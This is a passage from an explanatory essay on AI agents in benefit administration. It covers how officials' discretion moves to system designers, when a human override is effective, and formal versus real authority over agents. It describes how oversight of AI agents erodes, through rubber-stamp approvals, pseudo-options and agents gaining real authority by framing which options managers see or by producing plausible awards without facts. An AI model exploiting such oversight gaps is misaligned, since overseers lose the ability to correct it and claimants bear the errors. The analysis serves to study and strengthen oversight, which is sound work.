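# Who can really override AI agents that run administrative processes

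## Administrative decisions, AI agents and the promise of a human in the loop

An administrative decision is a public body's ruling on a particular person's case, such as whether a tenant gets help with the rent, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, or whether a café may put tables on the pavement. Benefit decisions work in much the same way in most places. After someone applies, the agency gathers evidence, such as payslips, a tenancy agreement or a tax record, and checks it against the eligibility rules. If the applicant qualifies, the agency works out an amount, sends a notice with the result and the reasons, and starts to pay. An applicant who thinks the result is wrong can ask for a review and, in most systems, appeal to a tribunal or a court.

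Frontline officials, such as benefits officers and care assessors, are the public employees who handle these cases one by one. Much of the research literature calls them "street-level bureaucrats". They have discretion, which means they can choose between outcomes that the rules allow. For example, if the rules let an office accept a late claim when the claimant had good cause for the delay, someone has to judge whether a week in hospital counts. For decades, software has been shifting this discretion towards software designers. Some government offices now want AI agents to handle a case from application to decision, and they usually promise that a human will stay in the loop and can step in.

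### What an agent does that older software does not

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, forms and email. Earlier systems each handle one part of a tenant's benefits claim. A conventional program calculates the award from figures an official enters, using rules a programmer wrote in advance. A chatbot tells the tenant which documents to bring. A risk score ranks the claim by how likely it is to contain an error. An agent with the right permissions can read the tenancy agreement, find that the page with the rent is missing, email the tenant for it, look up the tenant's earnings, calculate the award, write the notice and order the payment. The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence set by a programmer.

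*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) insists that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution be kept separate. Predicting that a tenant's claim contains an error does not change her situation, and neither does recommending that it be refused, until someone acts on the advice. Refusing the claim is a decision, and stopping the money executes it. An agent can go through all four stages without stopping unless someone has built in a pause.

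Research on government AI often blurs such differences. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort the systems into five classes: hand-coded systems, whose rules people write; glass-box models, which learn from data but stay readable; black-box models, whose workings even experts cannot follow; general-purpose models, such as large language models; and agentic systems. Of the recent, highly cited papers they checked, 31% opened with one kind of system and then studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. Much of the evidence on how officials treat a machine's output comes from risk scores and hand-coded rules, so each finding has to be read with the kind of system in mind and may not apply to agents.

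### A housing benefit office with four officers

A fictional housing benefit office receives 400 claims a day and employs four officers, each with seven hours a day for casework. An agent handles each claim in 12 actions. It opens the application, checks the tenant's identity, reads the tenancy agreement, reads the payslips, queries the earnings database, looks for another claim at the same address, emails for a missing document, tests eligibility, calculates the amount, writes the notice, sends it and orders the payment.

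The officers have 28 hours a day between them. If they review every claim in full, with no phone calls or meetings, they have 4.2 minutes for each. If they approve every action separately, they have 4,800 approvals a day and 21 seconds for each.

An override is a person's act of stopping, changing or replacing what a system has proposed or done in a case. An officer overrides the agent by correcting the rent figure before the notice goes out, for example, or by recalling a payment that the agent has already ordered. Having this power on paper does not ensure that the officer will notice an error in time to use it. The officer's position in relation to the agent's work determines when an override is possible, and people who design or regulate these systems commonly distinguish three positions.

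A human in the loop approves each decision. In the housing office, the agent drafts an award, and no notice or payment goes out until an officer has read it and clicked "approve". This arrangement leaves 4.2 minutes for each claim.

A human on the loop watches the agent and intervenes only in exceptional cases. The agent sends notices and payments itself, while an officer monitors alerts and halts a payment if, for example, the claimed rent is three times what the neighbours pay. If one in ten of the 400 claims raised an alert, the officers would have 42 minutes for each of those 40. They would probably never look at the other 360 unless a tenant complained.

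A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews the results in aggregate. For example, an office manager decides how much the agent may award without asking, then reads a monthly table of payments, refusals and appeals, but may never open an individual claim.

Officials already disagree about whether to keep humans in the loop. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore" for a human in the loop. Rojas wants agents to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, which would put people on the loop or over it. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured humans in the loop. Both men work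 in IT and neither was discussing benefit claims, but the housing office also faces the shortage Rojas describes.

### How far agencies had gone by the end of 2026

The US Office of Management and Budget compiles a public inventory of the federal government's AI uses. It counted 3,611 at 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a similar total but only 41 agencies and growth of 69%, apparently because its 2024 figure is higher, at roughly 2,100. Asked whether the rise came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop it was "probably both and also NASA", which alone reported 425 uses.

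These totals are a poor guide to AI's role in decisions, because a tool that summarises meetings counts the same as a system that touches thousands of claims. At the Social Security Administration, 17 of the listed uses, just over half of its inventory, support service delivery and benefits processing. Across government, agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", a label for systems whose output is "the principal basis" for an outcome, so the classification depends on how much an agency believes its own staff contribute. Brookings found 32 uses that had the equivalent label in 2024 but lost it in 2025. In more than half of those cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency that presents its officials as the real decision-makers therefore has to report less about testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies had also left out some of the required information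 for more than 85% of the deployed systems that kept the label.

The states run much of the American safety net, and their best-documented uses of AI concern SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, formerly food stamps. About 36 million people receive it. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits, but under President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of it. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. The rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP. It leaves out eligible people who were wrongly turned away, so a state can lower its rate while still making that mistake.

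Michigan has responded with a case reader called MiCARA, which checks SNAP cases for likely errors and inconsistencies before approval. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), and the department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. In three months the system carried out 17,500 reviews and flagged $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars a review. The state has not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how much of officers' time goes to false alarms. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the civil liberties group has asked whether the state obtained federal approval and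 requested evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English.

Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from the analytics company SAS that scores cases by risk, so that workers can start with those most likely to contain mistakes. SAS says its software helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. West Virginia has bought the same software for nearly $900,000 and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning for the same purpose, while Maryland is still exploring tools to check work requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems that states are buying "untested".

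The Michigan and Nevada tools flag cases, and officials in both states say a worker then decides. Other reported uses are further from the decision. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) mentions chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also mentions a New Hampshire project that uses Google's Gemini model to streamline how people submit information for unemployment claims. In July 2026, officials at the federal Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace human claims processors. A congresswoman replied that some of the department's employees had complained of incorrect information from the claims tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

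Some systems in use also act on cases, but the clearest examples are much simpler machines. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to the states from the federal agency that oversees the programme, lists bots that follow fixed rules with no discretion. In Georgia, a bot fills in certain renewal applications and marks mismatches, and a state worker then recertifies the household. In Illinois, a bot processes a household's periodic report without a worker if nothing has changed, and creates a task for a worker if something has. In Texas, a bot compares the case file with death records and, on a perfect match for someone who lives alone, updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out. The Texas bot has no language model and no judgement, yet it starts the process of ending someone's food assistance. Michigan's far more sophisticated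 software does not do this, so we can't infer how much a system does unsupervised from how advanced it is.

The Food and Nutrition Service has stricter rules for technology that counts as AI. States must get the agency's approval before they start, and must explain how they will audit the technology's individual actions if a household appeals.

There is little evidence of AI agents deciding benefit claims from end to end. The Kansas Department of Labor, which handles unemployment claims, comes closest. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the department has rebuilt its computer system so that machines handle "auto-adjudication" and staff concentrate on cases that need human judgement. But auto-adjudication can run on fixed rules as easily as on a language model, and the article presents Kansas as part of a move to agents without showing that an agent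 makes the decisions. Many governments seem to be still preparing for agents. *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption* (Levinson, 2026) reports that the institute, a Washington research organisation, issued a playbook in September 2026 to help state and local leaders get ready.

### The name on the decision

The law governing SNAP requires state civil servants, or "merit system personnel", to certify each household, as Augusta Free Press' *USDA expands flexibility, encourages program integration in SNAP administration* explains. Michigan's health department relies on the same idea when its spokesperson says that the "eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The requirement that civil servants do this work is now under review. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the USDA Food and Nutrition Service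 invited states to propose trials in which people outside the civil service certify households.

Whoever is responsible for a decision may not be able to change it. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined home care under Medicaid, told Axios that the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically" until more than a year and a half after it began using it. De Liban was the state's opponent in court, and the system was an older kind of algorithm, not an AI agent. Still, Arkansas had to answer for the cuts to home care, including during the months when, by his account, none of its staff could explain how the software arrived at them.

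In the housing benefit office, a notice carries an officer's name, but the question is who can change the decision in practice. It may be the officer herself, the manager who sets her targets, the staff who configure the AI agent, the company that supplies it, the lawmakers who wrote the rules, or a reviewer or judge who sees the case months later.

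## How automation moves discretion away from frontline officials

Lipsky (1980) made the best-known case for the importance of frontline officials in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He argued that the decisions of welfare workers, teachers and police officers, added together, are the public policy that citizens actually get.

Frontline officials have discretion partly because they are short of time. A welfare worker with a huge caseload cannot treat every claimant individually, so she develops shortcuts that affect who gets a careful hearing. The rules also leave her room, sometimes because there are too many to apply in full. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were "encyclopedic" and kept changing, so staff could apply them only selectively, and adding more rules did not reliably reduce their discretion.

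Lipsky expected discretion to last because some situations are too complicated to write instructions for in advance, and others call for a response to the particular person, as when a judge weighs a defendant's circumstances. He also thought that discretion supported workers' self-respect and encouraged clients to believe that the worker could help them. But legislators and senior officials set benefit levels and categories of eligibility, and some frontline jobs, such as handling gun permits, involved little judgement. Lipsky wrote that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines, but in the Netherlands machines were already taking over parts of such decisions.

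### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced the change in two areas of Dutch government, student grants and traffic fines. The grants department began as a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials knew many of the applicants and decided case by case. They judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts. Some of their reasoning was very poor. Officials gave a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

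Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A printed letter required a fixed set of possible decisions, which required a fixed set of facts about each student, so officials had less and less discretion. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official accepted or rejected it. Officials were still formally responsible, but "in practice, they merely pressed a button".

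The department was turning into what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, where staff handle cases through a computer that has already settled most of the questions. After a 1986 law confirmed the change, staff typed in the students' forms, the computer decided each application, and a person assessed it only if the student objected.

About ten years later the agency started to do without the typists too. Students entered their own details, and other public bodies supplied the rest. In a system-level bureaucracy like this, nobody inside the agency handles routine cases. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

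Someone still has to decide what a vague term means before a computer can apply it, and in a system-level agency that discretion belongs to system designers, legal staff and IT experts. In the grants system, an administrative court rejected the way they had coded the rules on travel expenses. The software applied their misreading to every student it covered, whereas an official who misread the same rule would have got only her own cases wrong.

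The traffic fines show that law and organisation, rather than software, can remove an official's discretion. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if, say, a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and brought in a large shared computer system. Cameras photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. Drivers could still appeal, but a missing sign no longer led to a reduction. Neither the law nor the agency's organisation allowed for one, so giving officials an override button would not have helped.

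Bovens and Zouridis saw real gains in automation, since the software did not take into account details such as whether someone had come by car. But they suggested that the halfway stage, the screen-level agency, might be the worst of the three, because earlier research had found most errors where an expert system gave officials incomplete support and they relied on it too heavily. They limited their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under detailed laws. Laws made up of "if this, then that" rules convert easily into code, unlike laws that require an official to balance several interests.

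### Child benefit and income tax in the Netherlands

Two later Dutch cases show how large a share of decisions can be automated, though both involve fixed calculation rules and no AI agent. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes a child benefit process that starts when parents register a birth with their municipality. The data go to the Social Insurance Bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer made 77% of the decisions. Civil servants handled the cases that the system had marked as a possible fraud risk, and international cases for which the database lacked the necessary information. At the tax administration, the computer decides about 90% of the 11 million returns submitted each year, which leaves roughly 1.1 million for officials.

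Officials have discretion over the tax returns they handle, but the software determines which returns reach them. If its fraud rules don't flag a bad decision, no official will look at it unless the taxpayer complains.

Zouridis and colleagues note that in complicated areas of law, officials can still get the outcome they want by manipulating the information they feed into the system. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina describe American child welfare caseworkers who altered the scores they entered into an algorithm so that foster carers would receive more money. This works as an override, but it leaves a false record, and anyone who later checks the file will find a correct calculation based on wrong facts.

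In the two Dutch agencies this route had narrowed, because most of the data came from elsewhere. For example, employers' payroll software supplies the wages, and the tax decision then sets a person's official income, which other agencies use for means-tested schemes. Mistakes spread between agencies in the same way and are hard to retract. When an agency withdrew a decision that the system had stored as a code, staff sometimes could not delete the code and could only add a note that it was wrong.

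The designers' power also has limits. Both agencies ran old software that people had extended and patched for years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the code. Discretion may have moved to the people who built the system, but their successors cannot necessarily find the choices the builders made.

Ministers and top managers still hold formal authority, since they must approve each new application or link between databases. But at the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers steers much of what the software becomes, even though they have no formal power to decide. They work in a separate building nearby and periodically bring ideas to management.

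### Whether discretion moves, hides or spreads

Jorna and Wagenaar argued in 2007 that discretion had not left the front line. They studied the allocation of subsidies in the Netherlands and found that officials were still free to interpret the rules, but that the technology concealed this freedom. Goldsmith and Yang (2026) explain in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that the monitoring system recorded what staff had decided but not how much discretion they had used. A manager who read only the reports could easily mistake a judgement call for a routine application of the rules. The agency may then believe it has standardised a decision that its staff still shape.

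Others think technology can limit and help officials at the same time. Putri and Syahrina trace the two ideas to Buffat, who called them the curtailment thesis and the enablement thesis. An earnings database, for example, leaves a benefits officer less room to estimate a shopkeeper's income, but may also show her that a tenant lost a job last month and needs help quickly.

In *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested the curtailment thesis on 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. Inspectors whose work was more automated felt they had less discretion and enforced rules more legalistically. They also paid more attention to the views of others, such as fellow inspectors, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Perceived discretion explained neither difference in enforcement, so asking officials how free they feel is a poor way to find out how automation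 has affected their decisions.

In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles from 1998 to early 2017 and suggested that technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. A claimant might be treated more equally but receive less expertise or attention from officials. *Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) reviewed 168 articles, yet *Automating street-level discretion* (Northcott, 2025) still called the extent of automation's effect on frontline discretion unclear.

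Luo (2024), in *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, a master's thesis based on a systematic review, concluded that the shift Bovens and Zouridis described still exists mostly in theory, with few empirical findings to support it. The Dutch figures are compatible with that conclusion. Two agencies with detailed rules and good data made most of this shift, and Luo accepts that large agencies of this type can make it more easily. Their experience does not show that a care assessment service would do the same.

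In Putri and Syahrina's review of 21 empirical studies, the loss of discretion varied widely between sectors. Officials lost the most in employment services, where staff sort jobseekers into standard categories. In Sweden, the system left employment officials feeling like operators with little professional judgement of their own. Portuguese employment officials kept much more control, possibly because the system there was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010. In social welfare, software left officials with discretion mainly in exceptional cases. Police decision-makers kept the most discretion, but that finding rests on a single study, as does the one on courts.

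Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI spreads discretion across the levels of an organisation. Two years earlier, in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), they had called Bovens and Zouridis's worry about shrinking human discretion "understandable but imprecise". Their newer paper is mainly conceptual, but some of its examples are useful. In two Swedish municipalities, caseworkers who find that an automated routine has misclassified applications work with IT staff to adjust the rules. This gives them some control over all future cases, though they have lost some over individual ones. Managers can also gain control. Commanders in Brazil's environmental police can now watch patrols and review their logs in real time, and officers say the dashboards have changed how they set priorities.

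In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy use "artificial discretion" for AI that supports or automates the judgements an official would otherwise make. They compare it with human discretion on tasks that differ in how specific they are and how complex their setting is. They expect it to handle more cases, cost less and improve quality, but have serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility. The term is useful for decisions that no fixed rule produces. It becomes misleading if it suggests that the software is an official with discretion of its own, because people and companies still determine what the software can do and can be asked to account for it.

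### What changes when the system is an agent

Most of these studies concern fixed rules or risk scores. Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to suit laws that a designer could turn into "if this, then that", and Lipsky thought much frontline work would never fit such a format. An agent built on a language model can apply a rule without this conversion, which removes one of the obstacles to automating harder cases. The housing benefit office can instruct its agent to accept a late claim if the tenant had good cause, and the agent will apply those words to a letter about a week in hospital. It may do so badly, but a vague rule no longer guarantees that an official will decide the case.

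Suppose 20 of the office's 400 daily claims arrive late. When the four officers decided these themselves, each took five, and an unusually strict officer affected only her own five. A conventional program would have required a designer to write down what counts as good cause, perhaps a hospital stay of at least three days, and a lawyer could have read that rule and objected. With the agent, the office writes one sentence and the model decides what counts as good cause. If the agent accepts tenants who were in hospital but refuses those whose children were in hospital, nobody in the office chose that distinction. It exists only as a pattern in the results, so the office will discover it only by comparing many decisions or running test claims.

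Older systems have also departed from the law. Putri and Syahrina report that Poland's employment service scored jobseekers on criteria that were not in the legislation, such as willingness to relocate. But the scoring's designers had at least put those criteria into the system, where someone could look for them.

The agent's interpretation of "good cause" depends partly on how the supplier trained the model, which may make it more or less likely to accept an explanation without proof. An update can change that interpretation. If it cuts the share of late claims that the agent accepts from 70% to 60%, the office will refuse two more tenants a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days, even though the law, the instructions and the staff have not changed. In the Dutch agencies, new software needed a decision from a minister or top manager. An office that lets its supplier update the model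 automatically has given up that check, possibly without realising it.

People also exercise discretion when they set an agent's permissions and thresholds. If the agent cannot email a tenant to ask for proof of a hospital stay, it may refuse a claim that an officer would have settled with a phone call. If the office sends an officer only awards above £1,000 a month, she will never see a refusal, because a refused claim has no award.

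Officials also lose some control over the inputs. A caseworker who types in the facts can slant them, but in the housing office the agent reads the payslips and queries the earnings database itself. The officer can influence the result through the inputs only if she has permission to correct the record before the agent calculates the award.

The table shows where people make the choices that shape the agent's decisions in the housing office, and who controls each of those places. Other offices may divide the work differently.

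| Where the choice lies | What it can settle | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Law and official guidance | Whether a late claim can succeed at all | Lawmakers and the ministry |
| Instructions to the agent | How the office words "good cause", and what the agent does when two documents conflict | The staff who configure the agent, with the manager's approval |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent can email a tenant, search a database or order a payment | The office's IT staff and manager, and the agencies that own the databases |
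| Data | Which earnings figure the agent treats as current | Employers and other agencies, and any officer with permission to correct the record |
| Thresholds | Which claims go to an officer before a notice goes out | The manager and the staff who configure the agent |
| Model version | How the agent reads the same instruction after an update | The supplier, which may also be able to suspend the service, unless the contract lets the office keep a version |
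| Training | How readily the model believes an explanation without proof | The company that trained the model, which may not be the one that sold the agent |
| The individual claim | Whether a wrong rent figure stays in the award | The officer, if the claim reaches her and she has the time and permission to change it |

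## What makes an override effective

An officer has an effective override if she can notice that a decision is wrong and change the outcome in time, under her actual working conditions. A formal override is only the right, on paper or on screen, to do so. Suppose a tenancy agreement gives the rent as £650 a month, the housing office's agent reads it as £560, and the award comes out £90 too low. If the officer has 4.2 minutes for the claim, her override is effective if she would spot the mismatch in that time, can correct the figure, and can get the right award to the tenant before the rent is due. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) defines effective oversight in much the same way, as detecting wrong outputs and stepping in to prevent harm.

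Other powers, such as signing off, can be mistaken for an override. An officer who signs off puts her name to a decision, but she can sign 100 awards a day without being able to change any of them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) says approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise the checkpoint may become "ceremonial", and the person who signs may take the blame for results she could not control.

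Editing the inputs changes the outcome. An officer who replaces the misread £560 with the true £650 has overridden the agent honestly. If she enters £700 because she thinks the scheme is too mean, she is getting round a rule she has no power to override, as the child welfare caseworkers did when they altered their scores.

An appeal has to come from the tenant, who must first suspect a mistake. Someone else then reviews the claim, often weeks after the tenant was underpaid. Shutdown stops the agent for everyone. An officer with no other control is unlikely to halt all 400 claims over one wrong rent figure, and doing so would not produce the right award anyway.

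### Four conditions, and how each can fail

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk. On their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action open to her would avert it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). An overseer is effective only if she meets all four conditions, so the £90 error can go uncorrected if any one of them is missing.

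Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An officer lacks it if she finds the misread rent and clicks "reject", but the agent already ordered the payment overnight and the button only adds a note to the file. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". Their examples are a broken stop button and a situation in which everyone ignores what the overseer does. A button that halts an entire production line is still a real option, even if people are reluctant to press it. How much power an overseer needs depends on the work. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the software's advice and report the problem to the supplier.

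Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve. Suppose the reject button works, but the officer's screen shows only a name, an amount and a green tick, and the tenancy agreement is in a database she cannot open. She is willing to correct the award but cannot find out that it is wrong.

Access to the documents may not be enough either. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. The participants had a sample solution for each exercise and 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

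Self-control means that the overseer can choose any course open to her and follow through. An officer might see that the rent is wrong and mean to reject the award, but click "approve" out of habit because she is exhausted at the end of a double shift. Sterz and colleagues also mention jobs so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Boredom will often damage epistemic access too, because an officer whose mind has wandered does not see the error.

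Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. The officer lacks them if she sees the error, has a working override button and is alert, but lets the award through because a correction takes ten minutes and her manager counts completed claims. Unsuitable intentions sometimes come from a flaw in the person's character, as in Sterz and colleagues' example of a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Organisations can also create them. If officers have to file a report after each override, they may leave an output alone because they expect to have no good explanation for changing it.

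Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context, but leave open how much is enough. For the housing office, a reasonable standard would depend on how much harm the errors cause. An officer who catches half of all errors may be good enough when the errors are £5 each, but not when they are wrongful refusals.

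They also argue that moral responsibility requires only the first three conditions, not fitting intentions. If they are right, an officer who could not have known about the misread rent is not morally responsible for missing it, even though the notice carries her name. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with one. Benefit officers in a similar position may feel the same way, but this evidence is indirect because the experiment used a drone scenario.

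### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe a person, while the related idea of meaningful human control describes the whole arrangement of people and software. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into two requirements in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began by observing that a person can be in the loop without being in control. She may, for instance, be able to influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally.

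Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. If the housing office decides to be more lenient about late claims after a flood, an agent that tracks the office's reasons will accept more late claims.

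A system can track immediate reasons and still miss the purpose behind them. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but fails to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The housing agent might ask for every missing payslip on time and refuse everyone who does not answer within seven days, as its instructions require, although the scheme exists to keep people in their homes. An officer who checked the agent's steps one by one would find nothing to override. Baum and colleagues think this kind of failure is typical of agents. Individual actions may have low stakes while their combined effect is severe, and the harm may happen before anyone can see the pattern.

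The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and can properly bear moral responsibility for it. By Kevin De Liban's account, Arkansas would have struggled to name such a person on its own staff during the first year and a half of using its home care algorithm.

An effective override helps with meaningful control but is not enough for it, because an officer may be able to stop any claim she likes while the agent's decisions still respond poorly to the law's purposes. An agent's decisions may also respond well to those purposes even if no officer could stop it in time.

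### Why a better agent gets less checking

Learning enough to override a decision takes effort, and an overseer has to decide how much effort each case deserves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this choice for a superior and a subordinate. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's proposal. But if she knows too little about the options, she approves it for fear of picking something worse, and the subordinate then has the real authority.

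In the model, the superior finds out which option is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, he proposes his and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides in (1 − E)e of cases. Their interests agree to degree a, which in the simplest version is the chance that both prefer the same option. She gains B when she gets her preferred option, and checking costs her g(E). Her expected payoff is

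EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E).

If she checks and learns the answer, she gets B. If she doesn't, she still gets aeB on average by approving what he proposes. Checking is therefore worth only the difference, B(1 − ae), and her best effort is the point where this equals the cost of a little more checking:

B(1 − ae) = g′(E).

The subordinate can stand for an AI agent and the superior for an officer. Let B = 1, a = 0.9 and g = E²/2, so g′(E) = E and the officer's best effort is 1 − 0.9e. The table compares a mediocre agent with a very good one.

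| | Agent informed in 50% of cases | Agent informed in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's best checking effort, E | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Cases the agent decides, (1 − E)e | about 23% | about 81% |
| Cases the agent decides against the officer's preference | about 2% | about 8% |
| Cases in which the officer gets her preferred outcome | about 75% | about 88% |

The officer checks the better agent far less. She is right to, because she gets the outcome she wants more often and with less effort. But she also misses more unwanted decisions. In an office with 400 claims a day, the number she misses rises from about 9 a day to about 32. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real office.

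The best effort in the model is the level that is best for the officer, who may not be the person a mistake harms. If a wrong award harms the tenant badly but barely affects the officer, the officer's B might be 0.2 instead of 1. Even with the mediocre agent, her best effort would then fall from 0.55 to 0.11. An office that wants more checking therefore has to make checking easier or give officers a stronger reason to care about the result.

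Aghion and Tirole list other things that shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision. They note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have time only to approve it. They also show that when stopping a project already under way is expensive, a superior will overrule her subordinate only if letting it continue would lose more. In the housing office, if recalling a payment costs £60 in staff time, an officer who thinks only of the budget will let a £40 overpayment stand.

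An uninformed superior can sometimes still exert control, however. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one option would seriously harm her and the subordinate can supply evidence that she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful option. An officer with no time to investigate could likewise refuse any award that arrives without the page of the tenancy agreement showing the rent. She needs the page itself, which she can check at a glance, rather than the agent's summary of it.

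Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, so applying their model to AI agents is an interpretation, and parts of it do not fit. In the model, a subordinate investigates less when his superior interferes more, because he expects her to overrule him. This is their main reason for leaving subordinates alone. An AI agent's chance of finding the answer depends mostly on its training, tools and permissions, so an office has little reason to check less for fear of discouraging it. The subordinate in the model also prefers to admit ignorance when he has learned nothing. A language model that lacks the facts may produce a plausible award anyway, which makes blind approval more dangerous than in the model.

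It is also unclear whose interests *a* measures when the subordinate is software. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambition of its own is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, permitted actions and data. On that view, *a* measures how closely the officer's interests match those of the people who configured or trained the agent. An officer who approves without checking gives those people real authority.

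Two papers apply the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see and how to frame the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) extends Aghion and Tirole's model to pairs of workers and AI systems, but it associates the AI's superior information with formal authority, whereas in the original model information is the source of real authority.

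The closest formal model comes from Athey, Bryan and Gans's *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation chooses whether a person or an AI system decides, and wants the person to keep making an effort to learn what is at stake. To encourage that effort, it may do best to invest less in the AI's reliability, or even to adopt a system that may be biased. This would be a strange policy for a benefits office, since tenants would bear the extra errors, but the result shows how much an organisation may have to give up to keep a person paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right.

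### What happens if the officer says no

An officer may also approve an award she knows is wrong, because refusing it would be worse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this problem in local votes on public spending. A committee or bureau, which they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget. Voters can accept or reject it but cannot amend it. If they reject it, they get a fallback usually fixed by law, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The setter knows what the voters want and prefers the largest budget that will pass. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get through.

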